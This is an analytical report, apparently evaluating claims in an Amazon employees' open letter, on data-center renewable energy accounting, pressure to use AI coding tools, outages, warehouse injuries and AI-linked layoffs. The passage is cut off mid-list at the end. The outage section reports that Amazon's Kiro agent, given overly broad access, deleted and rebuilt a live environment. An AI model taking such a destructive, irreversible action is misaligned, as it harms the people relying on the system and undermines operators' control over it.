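AECJ made its estimate in *Burns Trust*, a report it released in July 2024. The group averaged the renewable share of electricity across the US states and regions where Amazon had data centers, giving more weight to places with more data centers, and got 22%. In the region that includes Northern Virginia, where Amazon has its largest cluster, the share was as low as 7%.

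AECJ's 22% and Amazon's 100% don't really contradict each other. The 22% is roughly the grid part of Amazon's formula, calculated for US data centers only. Amazon reaches 100% by adding its projects, and the dispute is over whether those projects should count.

The 22% is a poor measure of what Amazon has done. If Amazon pays for a wind farm in Ohio, AECJ's method spreads the benefit over every customer on that grid and gives Amazon hardly any credit. AECJ also counted buildings instead of the power they use, and it left out nuclear power, which matters a lot in Virginia. According to AECJ, Dominion Energy, the main utility there, generated 60% of its electricity from fossil fuels in 2023 and only 1.5% from renewables, with nuclear making up most of the remainder. The 22% also doesn't measure whether renewable power was available in the hours Amazon used electricity. A true hourly and local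 score for Amazon probably lies between the two percentages, but Amazon has not published one.

AECJ had better evidence on where Amazon's projects were. It estimated that 15 of the 29 AWS regions (clusters of data centers) had no Amazon renewable project on the same grid in 2022. Only 49% of the energy from Amazon's operating projects was on a grid with AWS data centers, or 42% with planned projects included. In Saudi Arabia, an extreme case, Amazon announced $5.3 billion of data centers in 2024, although oil and gas had supplied all of the country's electricity in 2022. Amazon's latest report lists one Saudi renewable project, with a capacity of 2 megawatts.

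The group also found that unbundled certificates made up 68% of Amazon's RECs in a 2023 disclosure, and concluded that this share funded no new renewable energy. That conclusion goes too far. Judging by its methodology, Amazon would object that a project takes two to three years to go from contract to operation, and that it buys certificates to match the output it expects from projects it has already signed. If those projects get built, the certificates were a stopgap. But Amazon's electricity use grew by a quarter in 2022, and a company growing that fast will always be waiting for its next projects and buying certificates in the meantime.

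### What hourly matching does to emissions

The best-known evidence for the signers' side comes from Princeton University. In *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues compared how companies' different ways of buying clean electricity affect a whole power system. According to the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, they modelled the western United States and allowed companies' purchases to change both how existing plants run and which new ones get built.

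Annual matching had zero or nearly zero long-run effect on emissions, even when the clean power was new and local. Solar was already cheap enough in much of the region that developers would have built it anyway, so a company that signs a contract for a solar farm may only replace another buyer. Hourly matching cut emissions significantly because participants had to pay for clean power at times when the market was not already providing it. It also brought newer clean technologies into use earlier.

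"Additional" is the hardest word in the demand to verify, because nobody can observe whether someone would have built a new solar farm without Amazon's contract. Hourly matching provides some evidence, since few developers would build a 12-hour battery without a customer who wanted one.

Annual matching does better in some other models. In EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, a study of the United States by a power-industry research institute, annual matching achieved 13% to 38% of the emissions cuts that hourly matching did. An earlier Princeton study, *System-level Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-free Electricity Procurement*, used a model that chooses the cheapest mix of plants to meet future demand. Volts, an energy newsletter, noted that hourly matching did better than annual matching in that study only when buyers covered a very high share of their hours. The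 advantage was small in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the eastern US, because fossil plants there supplied the extra power at nearly all hours, so the timing of clean power mattered less.

Princeton's near-zero result also depends on the US tax credits that made wind and solar cheap to build at the time of the study. Congress has since moved up the end date of those credits. With less subsidy, developers will build fewer solar farms that have no corporate customer, so annual purchases by companies such as Amazon may now make more difference than Xu and colleagues found.

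Google, the main corporate advocate of hourly matching, has funded some of this research. Riepin and Brown concluded in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) that hourly matching reduces emissions in every location they examined, and a Google grant supported Riepin. Google is also a founding member of a technology consortium at Princeton, according to the university's Andlinger Center. EPRI agrees that hourly matching does more, so the funding is unlikely to explain the result.

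### What it costs

Hourly matching could cost buyers over $20 more per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive's summary of the Princeton working paper. For the 100-megawatt data center above, an extra $20 comes to about $17.5 million a year. At $0.35 per REC, the lowest price AECJ quotes, the owner could cover the same year's use for about $300,000. This difference helps explain why companies like RECs.

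Canary Media adds that the premium rises as a buyer gets closer to covering every hour, especially if it can use only today's technologies. The last few percent require equipment that sits idle except on the worst days of the year. The 100% requirement is therefore an expensive part of the signers' demand, and Amazon could probably get most of the benefit by covering 90% or 95% of its hours.

Even so, Amazon could afford it. The company used 38,725 gigawatt-hours in 2022. Its location-based emissions have since grown by about 70%, which suggests that it used at least 66,000 gigawatt-hours in 2025. A premium of $20 per megawatt-hour would cost $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest in 2026. The premium would certainly be higher for a buyer of Amazon's size in a tight market, but even a premium five times as high would cost 3% of that investment.

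### The case for buying clean power elsewhere

Amazon wants a different test, and it co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that wants accounting rules to reward the investments that cut the most carbon, wherever they are. A solar farm that displaces coal avoids roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as one that displaces gas. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) forecasts that coal will supply more than 70% of India's power in 2026, and names Amazon as the country's largest corporate buyer of renewable energy. Under a strict local rule, Amazon could count its Indian solar farms only towards its Indian data centers, so it would have less reason to build more than those data centers need.

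Amazon estimates that its whole clean energy portfolio will avoid 48 million tonnes of CO2e a year once it is all running. That is more than twice the location-based emissions from its electricity. Gavin McCormick, who runs the non-profit WattTime, argued more generally in Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* that strict rules that work and lax rules that don't are wrongly presented as the only choices, when there are also "cheap but more impactful options".

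Xu and colleagues also tested a version of this idea, and it did no better than annual matching. Their buyers estimated how much carbon a purchase avoids based on which plants would reduce their output at that moment. This leaves out the slower effect on what developers build next, the same weakness that undermines annual matching. The figure of 48 million tonnes may have this problem too, because it holds only if the projects would not have gone ahead without Amazon.

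That result for the western US may not apply to India, where a corporate contract might well decide whether a solar farm gets built instead of a coal plant. If Amazon could show that, buying there would be the better use of its money, but it would not make the company's claim about its own data centers more accurate. A solar farm in India also would not help people near the data centers, who, AECJ objects, live with the effects of the facilities' power use. AECJ says a utility delayed closing coal plants in West Virginia to help supply Northern Virginia.

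### The rules in 2026

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has been trying to settle this argument, so far without success. In July 2025 its standards board approved a proposal that would have added two of the signers' conditions to the market-based method. Large companies would have had to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour and buy power that could plausibly reach the place where they used it. The protocol exempted smaller companies and planned to protect existing contracts.

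GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses by the end of January 2026, and most were unfavourable. According to Trellis, only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Non-profits and academics were evenly split. Opponents' main fear was that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. In July the board asked its technical group to work on several reporting approaches instead of one. The protocol had originally planned to have final text by mid-2026, but Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports that it expects to publish the new standard in 2027, after a second consultation.

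Many of the practical objections are weak when Amazon makes them. Mike Nolan, an adviser at the energy company Schneider Electric, opposes a mandatory rule partly because most firms have no energy team or data analysts to handle it. But he accepts in pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that large technology companies have such staff. His objection that many regions lack hourly records is stronger.

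The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, has compromised on hourly matching. It is optional for now, but big electricity users will have to disclose how well their clean power matches their use each hour, as Wright (2026) explains in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. This disclosure would show how far Amazon is from meeting the signers' demand, but the initiative removed Amazon from its list of companies some years ago after Amazon failed to submit its targets. Amazon has promised to publish its carbon-free share, but its sustainability report does not specify whether the share will be calculated hourly or annually.

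Some companies already buy clean energy by the hour. In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy at all hours, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. Microsoft was another early supporter of this approach. BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026) reports that AstraZeneca and Unilever have backed a newer group. The market is still small. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* describes monthly auctions of hourly certificates that began on the PJM grid in October 2025. Trading volume rose by 437% in a year, from a very low base, and evening hours fetched the highest prices, as the solar example would suggest.

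### Whether Amazon could do it while growing this fast

If Amazon's whole clean energy portfolio were running, it would generate about twice the company's estimated use in 2025. But much of the portfolio is in the wrong place or produces at the wrong time to provide local energy 24/7. S&P Global finds that about 35% of Amazon's American wind and solar capacity is in Texas, which has its own grid with very few links to the rest of the country. Solar, which generates only in daylight, makes up more than half of the portfolio worldwide.

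The bigger obstacle is how fast Amazon is adding data centers, with more than 1.2 gigawatts of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025 alone. A solar farm in a sunny part of the US averages about a quarter of its maximum output, so supplying that much new load around the clock would take roughly 5 gigawatts of panels, plus more than 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the nights. The carbon-free projects that Amazon announced in the US in all of 2025 total 5.5 gigawatts. Its solar projects with batteries grew from 2.1 gigawatts to 2.3.

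At its present rate of growth, then, Amazon could not meet the letter's demand that covers "all data centers" within the next few years, however much it paid. The Princeton models don't contradict this, because they plan a grid for a future year and assume that developers can build it. In practice, a wind farm can wait years for a grid connection.

Amazon could meet the demand at some existing sites, and at new ones if it opened data centers only when enough clean power was ready nearby. It would then have to build more slowly or choose sites primarily for their power supply. The signers might see this as the point of the demand, since they object to the "warp-speed" rollout. At GW Ranch, however, Amazon chose to use gas rather than wait.

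### Nuclear power

The signers ask for "renewable" energy, which excludes nuclear power. Google and the Princeton researchers use "carbon-free," which includes it. If the purpose is to stop data centers from causing more fossil fuel to be burned, the exclusion makes the demand harder to meet for no climate benefit. Reactors run day and night in all seasons, which is difficult for the solar farm and its battery. There are other reasons to object to nuclear power, such as waste and cost, but the signers give no reason for excluding it.

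Whether Amazon's nuclear deals serve that purpose depends on the age of the reactor. Amazon has a deal with Talen for power from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and in February 2026 it signed another for up to 1.2 gigawatts from Comanche Peak in Texas. Both plants were already running. They can supply Amazon locally and at all hours, but unless they would otherwise have closed, their other customers then need power from elsewhere, which in those states may well come from gas. Regulators blocked Amazon's first plan for Susquehanna, which would have connected the data centers directly to the plant, because of the effect on other customers.

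New nuclear reactors would meet every requirement except being renewable. But the first X-energy project that Amazon is backing, a set of four small reactors in Washington state, would produce 320 megawatts, about a quarter of the data center capacity that Amazon added in the last three months of 2025.

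## Whether staff are made to use AI and to produce more with it

The letter's signers wrote that "Amazon is forcing us to use AI" and that managers expected more output on shorter timelines. This claim is much easier to check now than in November 2025, when the public evidence was mostly interviews. Reporters have since obtained internal documents with adoption goals, output targets and usage figures.

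### What employees told reporters

The first press interviews about the letter included complaints about doubled workloads and "slop", and an account of an AI-written project that failed. These accounts all came from a handful of anonymous people, so they cannot show how common such experiences were.

Similar complaints had surfaced six months earlier. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, based on a May 2025 New York Times report, describes engineers who said Amazon had raised output goals and shortened deadlines. One said his team had shrunk by about half but still had to produce roughly as much code. Using AI was "technically optional", but engineers doubted they could keep up without it. Some felt like bystanders in their own jobs because they spent so much time reviewing AI-generated code.

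### Targets for output and use

The best evidence on output is a document from Amazon's retail division that Business Insider obtained in 2026. According to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*, Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams were aiming for a tenfold gain. The S-team, Amazon's senior leadership group, tracked their progress. About 60% of the division's engineering teams had adopted AI practices by February, and Amazon wanted 80%.

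For these teams, the document largely confirms the complaint about higher expected output. It also supports the complaint about shorter timelines, since a team that triples its releases without adding people or hours has a third as much time for each one. The document does not show whether AWS or non-engineering staff had similar targets.

Tripling output with a coding tool is hard. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part instantaneous, output rises by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. To triple output, a team has to save two-thirds of the time that goes into a release, including design, testing, review and meetings, and for a tenfold gain it has to save 90%. Amazon seems to understand this, since a spokesperson told Business Insider that the biggest gains came from using AI across the whole development process. A team could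 also hit the target, without benefiting anyone, by splitting its work into smaller releases.

Amazon had foreseen that sort of problem. Its document mentions Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. But in the same document Amazon told managers to "set clear adoption and engagement targets", and it tracked how many people used each tool and how often.

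An internal dashboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Roughly as Goodhart's law predicts, some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking. This practice is known as "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Amazon closed the dashboard in May 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell conceded that the dashboard had created extra costs and asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

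Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews. Several didn't believe it, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). One said there was "so much pressure" to use the tools. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* describes an employee who did hear in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, and who then cheated.

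Amazon's explanations of the dashboard's purpose are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said the company had never intended it to promote AI use for its own sake. But 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that the official announcement said the dashboard was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI tools.

### The October 2026 guidelines

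Amazon has since changed its advice to software engineers. In guidelines it circulated in September 2026 and published on 27 October, Amazon calls adoption rates, token use and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures when managers look at them apart from results. If an engineer's work does not benefit from current AI tools, that is "a finding, not a failing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. This is the closest Amazon has come to accepting the signers' complaint that they are made to use AI where it doesn't help.

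The guidelines still leave staff under considerable pressure to use AI. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) points out that Amazon still allows engineers and managers to use the flawed measures "with care and judgement" when considering careers and an organisation's performance. Amazon also suggests that managers look at the teams that use AI least, as well as those that use it most. TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* quotes Terk Terkowitz, the senior engineer who wrote the memo, warning that people who don't take the time to learn "risk being left behind".

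Nothing in the guidelines suggests that the open letter caused the change. A simpler explanation is that Amazon wanted to stop paying for computing wasted on pointless tasks. Other technology companies were cutting back for the same reason.

"Forcing" was a fair description of working under a team adoption goal, with a manager who could see individual usage and a recent round of layoffs in mind. It was too strong if it meant that every engineer had to use AI or face discipline, because no published document contains such a rule. Staff feedback in Amazon's retail document included objections to "centrally driven mandates". Amazon responded by promising a more collaborative approach and replacing manual progress reports with automatic tracking. This saves employees some work but doesn't give them more say over the targets.

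Amazon also collects satisfaction scores from staff who use the tools. If it published them, outsiders would learn much more about how common the complaints are than from further interviews.

### Which tools staff could use

For several months Amazon pushed its engineers to use AI but kept some of them from using the tools they preferred. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), published the day before the open letter, reported a memo from Treadwell and another senior vice president, Peter DeSantis. The memo, which Amazon confirmed, made Kiro the recommended coding tool and said the company did not plan to support additional tools from other companies. In October 2025 Amazon had already marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months. It briefly did the same to Anthropic's Claude Code, although it had invested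 about $8 billion in Anthropic.

Many engineers objected. Some had to promote Claude Code to AWS customers and thought it awkward that they could not freely use it themselves. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon relented in May 2026 and opened both tools to staff. The company said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, but Amazon was restricting the alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would have chosen freely.

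The employees in this dispute were asking for more AI, which complicates the letter's picture of staff who have it imposed on them. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, writes on the company's website that she built an app with Kiro after 25 years away from coding, and that more than 1,500 people in her organisation joined a competition to build their own. There is no reason to doubt that many staff like the tools, though an executive promoting them will naturally pick happy examples. Staff who enjoy using a coding agent can still resent a target for how often they use it.

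### The outages

In February and March 2026 the Financial Times linked Amazon's AI tools to two sets of service failures. Amazon disputed both reports.

| Incident | As first reported | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | A 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Kiro make changes and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in | A person had misconfigured access controls, which briefly disrupted one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
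| Amazon's retail site, early March 2026 | "GenAI-assisted changes" were one factor in a pattern of incidents going back months | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |

The Standard and Amazon disagree less about the AWS failure than they appear to. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* reports the claim that Kiro carried out the destructive step, and Amazon does not deny this in its rebuttal. Amazon argues that the wrong permissions would have been just as dangerous with any other tool, or with a person typing commands. That is true, though a person would probably have paused before deleting a live system. After the failure, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to such systems. It flatly denies the newspaper's claim that there was a second AWS outage.

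The retail failures were more serious for customers. Four severe incidents hit the site in a week, and one kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times' finding that someone had deleted the reference to AI from an internal document before a meeting about the failures. Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool supplied the advice, even though the engineer should have checked it.

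Neither case shows that pressure to use AI caused an outage, since the engineers may have used the tools willingly. The signers have better evidence in a note in which Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that this meant new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Either way, the company had set adoption targets before it finished establishing safeguards.

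### What studies of programmers have found

Some of the signers said that the tools did not save enough time to justify the extra work. There is good experimental evidence that this could happen. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models.

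The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain from AI than most people would, and they spent time checking and repairing what it wrote. The size of the slowdown was uncertain because only 16 people took part.

Larger experiments had found more favourable results, even with weaker tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which some of the 4,867 developers got an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. But counting completed tasks does not measure how large or useful each one was, so the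 result has some of the weaknesses of Amazon's release target.

In August 2025, METR began repeating its experiment with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown. They were probably also too low, because many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that the results were unreliable, but that developers were likely benefiting more from AI than a year earlier.

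In early 2025 a researcher could pay experienced programmers to work without AI and get a fair comparison. Within a year that had become difficult because participants refused to give AI up, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

If programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up, as the first METR trial suggests, then an Amazon manager's impression that a team is faster is weak evidence, and so is an engineer's impression that the tool is useless. Jassy's best-known figure is that Amazon's AI assistant saved the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years by cutting the time for a software upgrade from 50 days to a few hours. Such upgrades suit AI unusually well because they are repetitive and easy to test, so the saving does not carry over to everything else an engineer does.

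### Whether better tools answer the complaint

The coding tools of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones the signers described, and Amazon's staff can now use several of the leading ones. Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. An engineer who called the output "slop" in 2025 might reasonably judge it differently today. The complaint about quality is now much weaker, although the outages show that even a capable agent can do damage with bad information or too much access.

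Better tools do much less to reduce the workload, because managers can raise the target as the tools improve. Suppose a team makes ten releases a month and AI halves the work in each one. If the target stays at ten, the team has half its time free. If it rises to 20, the team works as hard as before. If it triples to 30, in line with the retail division's goal, the team has to find 50% more working time or cut corners. A tool that cut the work in each release to a third would close that gap until managers raised the target again.

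Research at another company suggests that employees also take on extra work without being told to. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports an eight-month study of about 200 employees at an American technology company. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but staff who did worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into their breaks and evenings. If that is typical, dropping mandates at Amazon would not by itself reduce workloads.

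ActivTrak, which sells work-tracking software, found a similar pattern in the records of 164,000 workers. Roytburg reports that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after people adopted AI tools, and time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The data are observational, so busier people taking up AI first could explain part of the change. Time in an app is also a poor measure of strain. Still, the finding fits the complaint of more work and tighter schedules better than Jassy's promise of jobs that are "even more exciting and fun".

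The signers wanted their working groups to give engineers a say in the targets. Better AI tools would not meet that demand, even if they worked perfectly.

### Warehouses and deliveries

The signers said that their colleagues in logistics had suffered most from faster work and injuries. Engineers describe a different problem. Amazon was timing warehouse workers long before it had coding agents, and its robots came from Kiva Systems, which it bought in 2012. Kiva's machines carry shelves to workers, who no longer walk the aisles. This saves effort but removes the pauses between picks, so a worker can repeat the same reach and lift many more times an hour.

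Many workers also have to meet a target for speed, known as the "rate". Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, describes how an algorithm sets the rate for staff in Amazon's British warehouses. One worker, whom it calls Aleah, said the work was "non-stop". She did not really know how Amazon calculated her rate, whereas an engineer with a release target can at least argue about what counts as a release.

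A study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, drawing partly on records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The non-severe injuries include strains and repetitive-motion problems that can keep someone off their normal duties. At those rates, a warehouse with 50 injuries of each kind would go to 30 severe and about 89 non-severe, which is more injuries overall.

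The researchers found evidence that faster work explained part of the increase. In online comments they collected, some workers at robotic sites reported lighter physical work but picking targets two or three times as high as elsewhere. Nobody verified those comments independently, and the injury records are now at least seven years old. Amazon has since introduced machines for other jobs, such as Vulcan, a robotic arm with a sense of touch that handles items stored beyond a comfortable reach. These might reduce strain in a way the older robots did not. But when Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) described Vulcan in October, it was working at only two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg, and Amazon did not plan to expand it until 2027.

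In December 2024, a Senate committee under Bernie Sanders reported on two internal Amazon projects from 2020 and 2021 that also examined pace and injury. One found a link between the two. The other estimated how many repetitive movements a worker could make before the risk of injury became substantial, and found that Amazon's quotas exceeded that limit. Both recommended a slower pace, but executives declined, according to Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*. Amazon replied that the documents were out of date, that conditions had improved and that a Washington State judge had rejected claims that it made employees work unsafely.

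Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2025 its rate of recordable injuries in American warehousing, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 39%, while its rate of injuries that led to time off fell by 79%. If half of all recordable injuries led to time off in 2019, about one in six would have in 2025. Like the robot study, this suggests a shift away from the worst injuries, though Amazon could get the same figures by moving more injured people to light duties instead of sending them home.

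Even so, Amazon's warehouses have higher injury rates than the industry. The Senate committee put their injury rate at 30% above the average for 2023. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly double that of other warehouses. The coalition has an interest in the result, but it used data that employers file with regulators. Its finding and Amazon's can both be true, because a company can improve on its own record and still have a higher injury rate than its competitors.

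The signers' claims about pace and injuries in the warehouses are therefore well supported. If they also meant that the recent AI rollout was to blame, the evidence is weaker, because the best of it concerns quotas and shelf-carrying robots that were in place years earlier. Newer AI could still make the pace worse. Amazon says DeepFleet, a set of AI models that directs robot traffic, has cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Shelves that arrive sooner leave the picker less time between items unless Amazon adjusts the rate.

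Much less is known about delivery drivers. Amazon reports that lost-time injuries in its American courier and delivery operations fell by 81% between 2019 and 2025, but many of its van drivers work for contractors, and that figure probably excludes their injuries.

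## Whether AI explains Amazon's job cuts

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026, after its chief executive told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. The company denies that AI was behind most of the cuts. If that is right, the signers' demand for a say over "AI-related layoffs" would have covered very few of the cuts.

### The cuts and Amazon's reasons

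In a message to employees in June 2025, Jassy wrote that he expected "efficiency gains from using AI extensively" to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years", but he gave no number. He also said that Amazon would need more people in some types of job, and that the net effect was hard to know.

Amazon's later explanations varied:

| Date | Event | Reason Amazon gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jassy forecasts a smaller corporate workforce | Efficiency gains from AI |
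| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 job cuts | Bureaucracy and layers of management; moving resources to the "biggest bets"; AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon must be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy discusses the cuts with investors | "It's culture"; not really about money or AI |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 job cuts | Bureaucracy and layers, with no mention of AI |
| July 2026 | Cuts in the artificial general intelligence (AGI) unit, number undisclosed | A sharper focus on the work that matters most to customers |
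| October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 job cuts, mainly in the Stores business | A regular review of team structures |
| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 job cuts in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources | A team structure that helps Amazon move fast |

Amazon's explanations for the October 2025 cuts are the hardest to reconcile. In the memo Amazon published, Galetti raised the question of why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, and answered it by talking about AI. The Daily Beast reported that a spokesperson said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts. Two days after the memo, Jassy told investors that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", according to *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

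These statements can all be true if Galetti meant that AI had made speed more important and Jassy meant that AI was not yet doing the work of the people who left. But a company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to speed up its competitors is still cutting them partly because of AI. Jassy's claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven" is harder to reconcile with Galetti's memo, since moving resources to bigger bets is a financial decision.

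By January, Amazon's official explanation no longer mentioned AI. In her second memo (Amazon, 2026), Galetti wrote that some teams had not finished reorganising in October and that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan". Amazon has roughly kept to that, since its known later rounds have been far smaller. People Matters' *Amazon cuts nearly 1,000 jobs in latest layoffs* describes the October 2026 round, which affected customer service, marketplace support and engineering. Sostav's *Amazon сократила тысячу сотрудников в разных подразделениях* reports about 250 cuts in devices and services that month, and Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, covers the December round.

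Jassy has not withdrawn his forecast. According to Harvard Gazette's *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (2026), he said at Harvard Business School in September 2026 that AI agents would be "doing a lot of jobs that humans are doing today", though he also expected new kinds of work to appear.

### Whether AI was already doing the work

Amazon has not published records that would show whether software took over these employees' tasks after they left. Such records would be the best evidence of whether AI replaced them. Amazon also has not published data on whether the cuts fell mostly on jobs that AI does well, or whether those jobs stayed empty, which would help too.

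The available evidence is mostly about what small teams can now do. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. If the whole company could work that way, it would need fewer people for the same output. But one unusual team's speed does not show why Amazon cut 14,000 jobs a year earlier, in the first big round of October 2025.

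AI may better explain the cuts in customer service. Jassy wrote in his June message that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI, and the October 2026 cuts included customer service jobs. This is what one would expect if AI were taking over the work, but Amazon could also have moved the jobs elsewhere or overstaffed them.

The timing makes it less likely that Amazon made the 30,000 cuts mainly because AI had replaced workers. AI tools improved a great deal during 2026, but Amazon made its largest cuts before most of that improvement and has announced only small ones since. If AI were steadily taking over jobs, the cuts should have grown as the tools got better.

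That argument is incomplete because a company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. The two big rounds equal about 9% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate staff, but the 350,000 figure dates from early 2023, the last time the company gave one, according to GeekWire. Nobody outside the company can say how many people it has hired since, or whether the corporate workforce has shrunk overall as Jassy predicted.

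Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, doubts that AI had replaced many people at Amazon by January. In the Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*, he says that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who finish their work earlier, and that employers need time to reorganise before they can turn that spare time into a smaller workforce. The same article describes N. Lee Plumb, whose job was to help his team adopt AI. Amazon laid him off in January, although he says only five people in the company used its Kiro coding tool more than he did. Heavy use of AI did not protect him from being laid off, but his case does not show that AI took over his job.

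### Whether Amazon cut jobs in expectation of AI

Amazon could also have cut jobs because it expected AI to make up for the lost staff later. The clearest proof would be a planning document that bases staff numbers on forecasts of what AI will do. No such document is public, but Jassy's statements suggest this explanation. He told staff in June that AI would reduce their numbers and urged them to get more done with "scrappier teams". His "not right now at least" in October allows that AI could become a reason later.

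This explanation fits the timing better, because a company that cuts in advance makes its deepest cuts before the tools are ready. It also matches the signers' complaint about becoming "easier to discard", which is about the company's intentions rather than what AI could do in 2025.

According to People Matters, Amazon has contacted former employees, including people it had laid off, about jobs in AWS and AI teams. Amazon may have cut too deeply, but it may equally have wanted different skills from those it had cut. It has not published the number of people who came back, which would help to settle this.

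Amazon's own explanation for the layoffs deserves more weight than critics tend to give it. Jassy said that years of fast growth had left the company with far more people and too many layers of management. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) notes that technology companies had hired heavily coming out of the pandemic. Halverson's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in historic wave of layoffs* reports that Amazon had also cut 27,000 jobs between late 2022 and early 2023. Generative AI was barely in use in offices then, so it can't explain those cuts.

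But if Amazon had already removed 27,000 jobs to correct its pandemic hiring, it needs another reason for removing 30,000 more three years later. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* reports that the October round included software engineers and applied scientists as well as senior program managers, and removing layers of management would not explain cutting engineers who manage nobody.

Amazon probably had jobs it could cut because it had over-hired, and its expectations of AI help explain why it was confident enough to cut so many in four months. The public evidence does not show how many of the 30,000 jobs Amazon would have kept if Jassy had expected nothing from AI.

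### Whether the savings pay for data centers

Some analysts think the cost of AI caused the layoffs. Verdict, a business technology site, argued that Amazon's profit fell far short of the investment its AI data centers needed, so the company had to borrow and keep its finances healthy, partly by cutting staff. Fortune (2025) likewise took the "biggest bets" in Galetti's memo to include data centers. Budget documents showing money moving from payroll to construction would support this explanation, but none are public.

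A rough estimate shows how much the cuts could contribute. It assumes that:

- all 30,000 jobs disappear for good and Amazon hires nobody in their place
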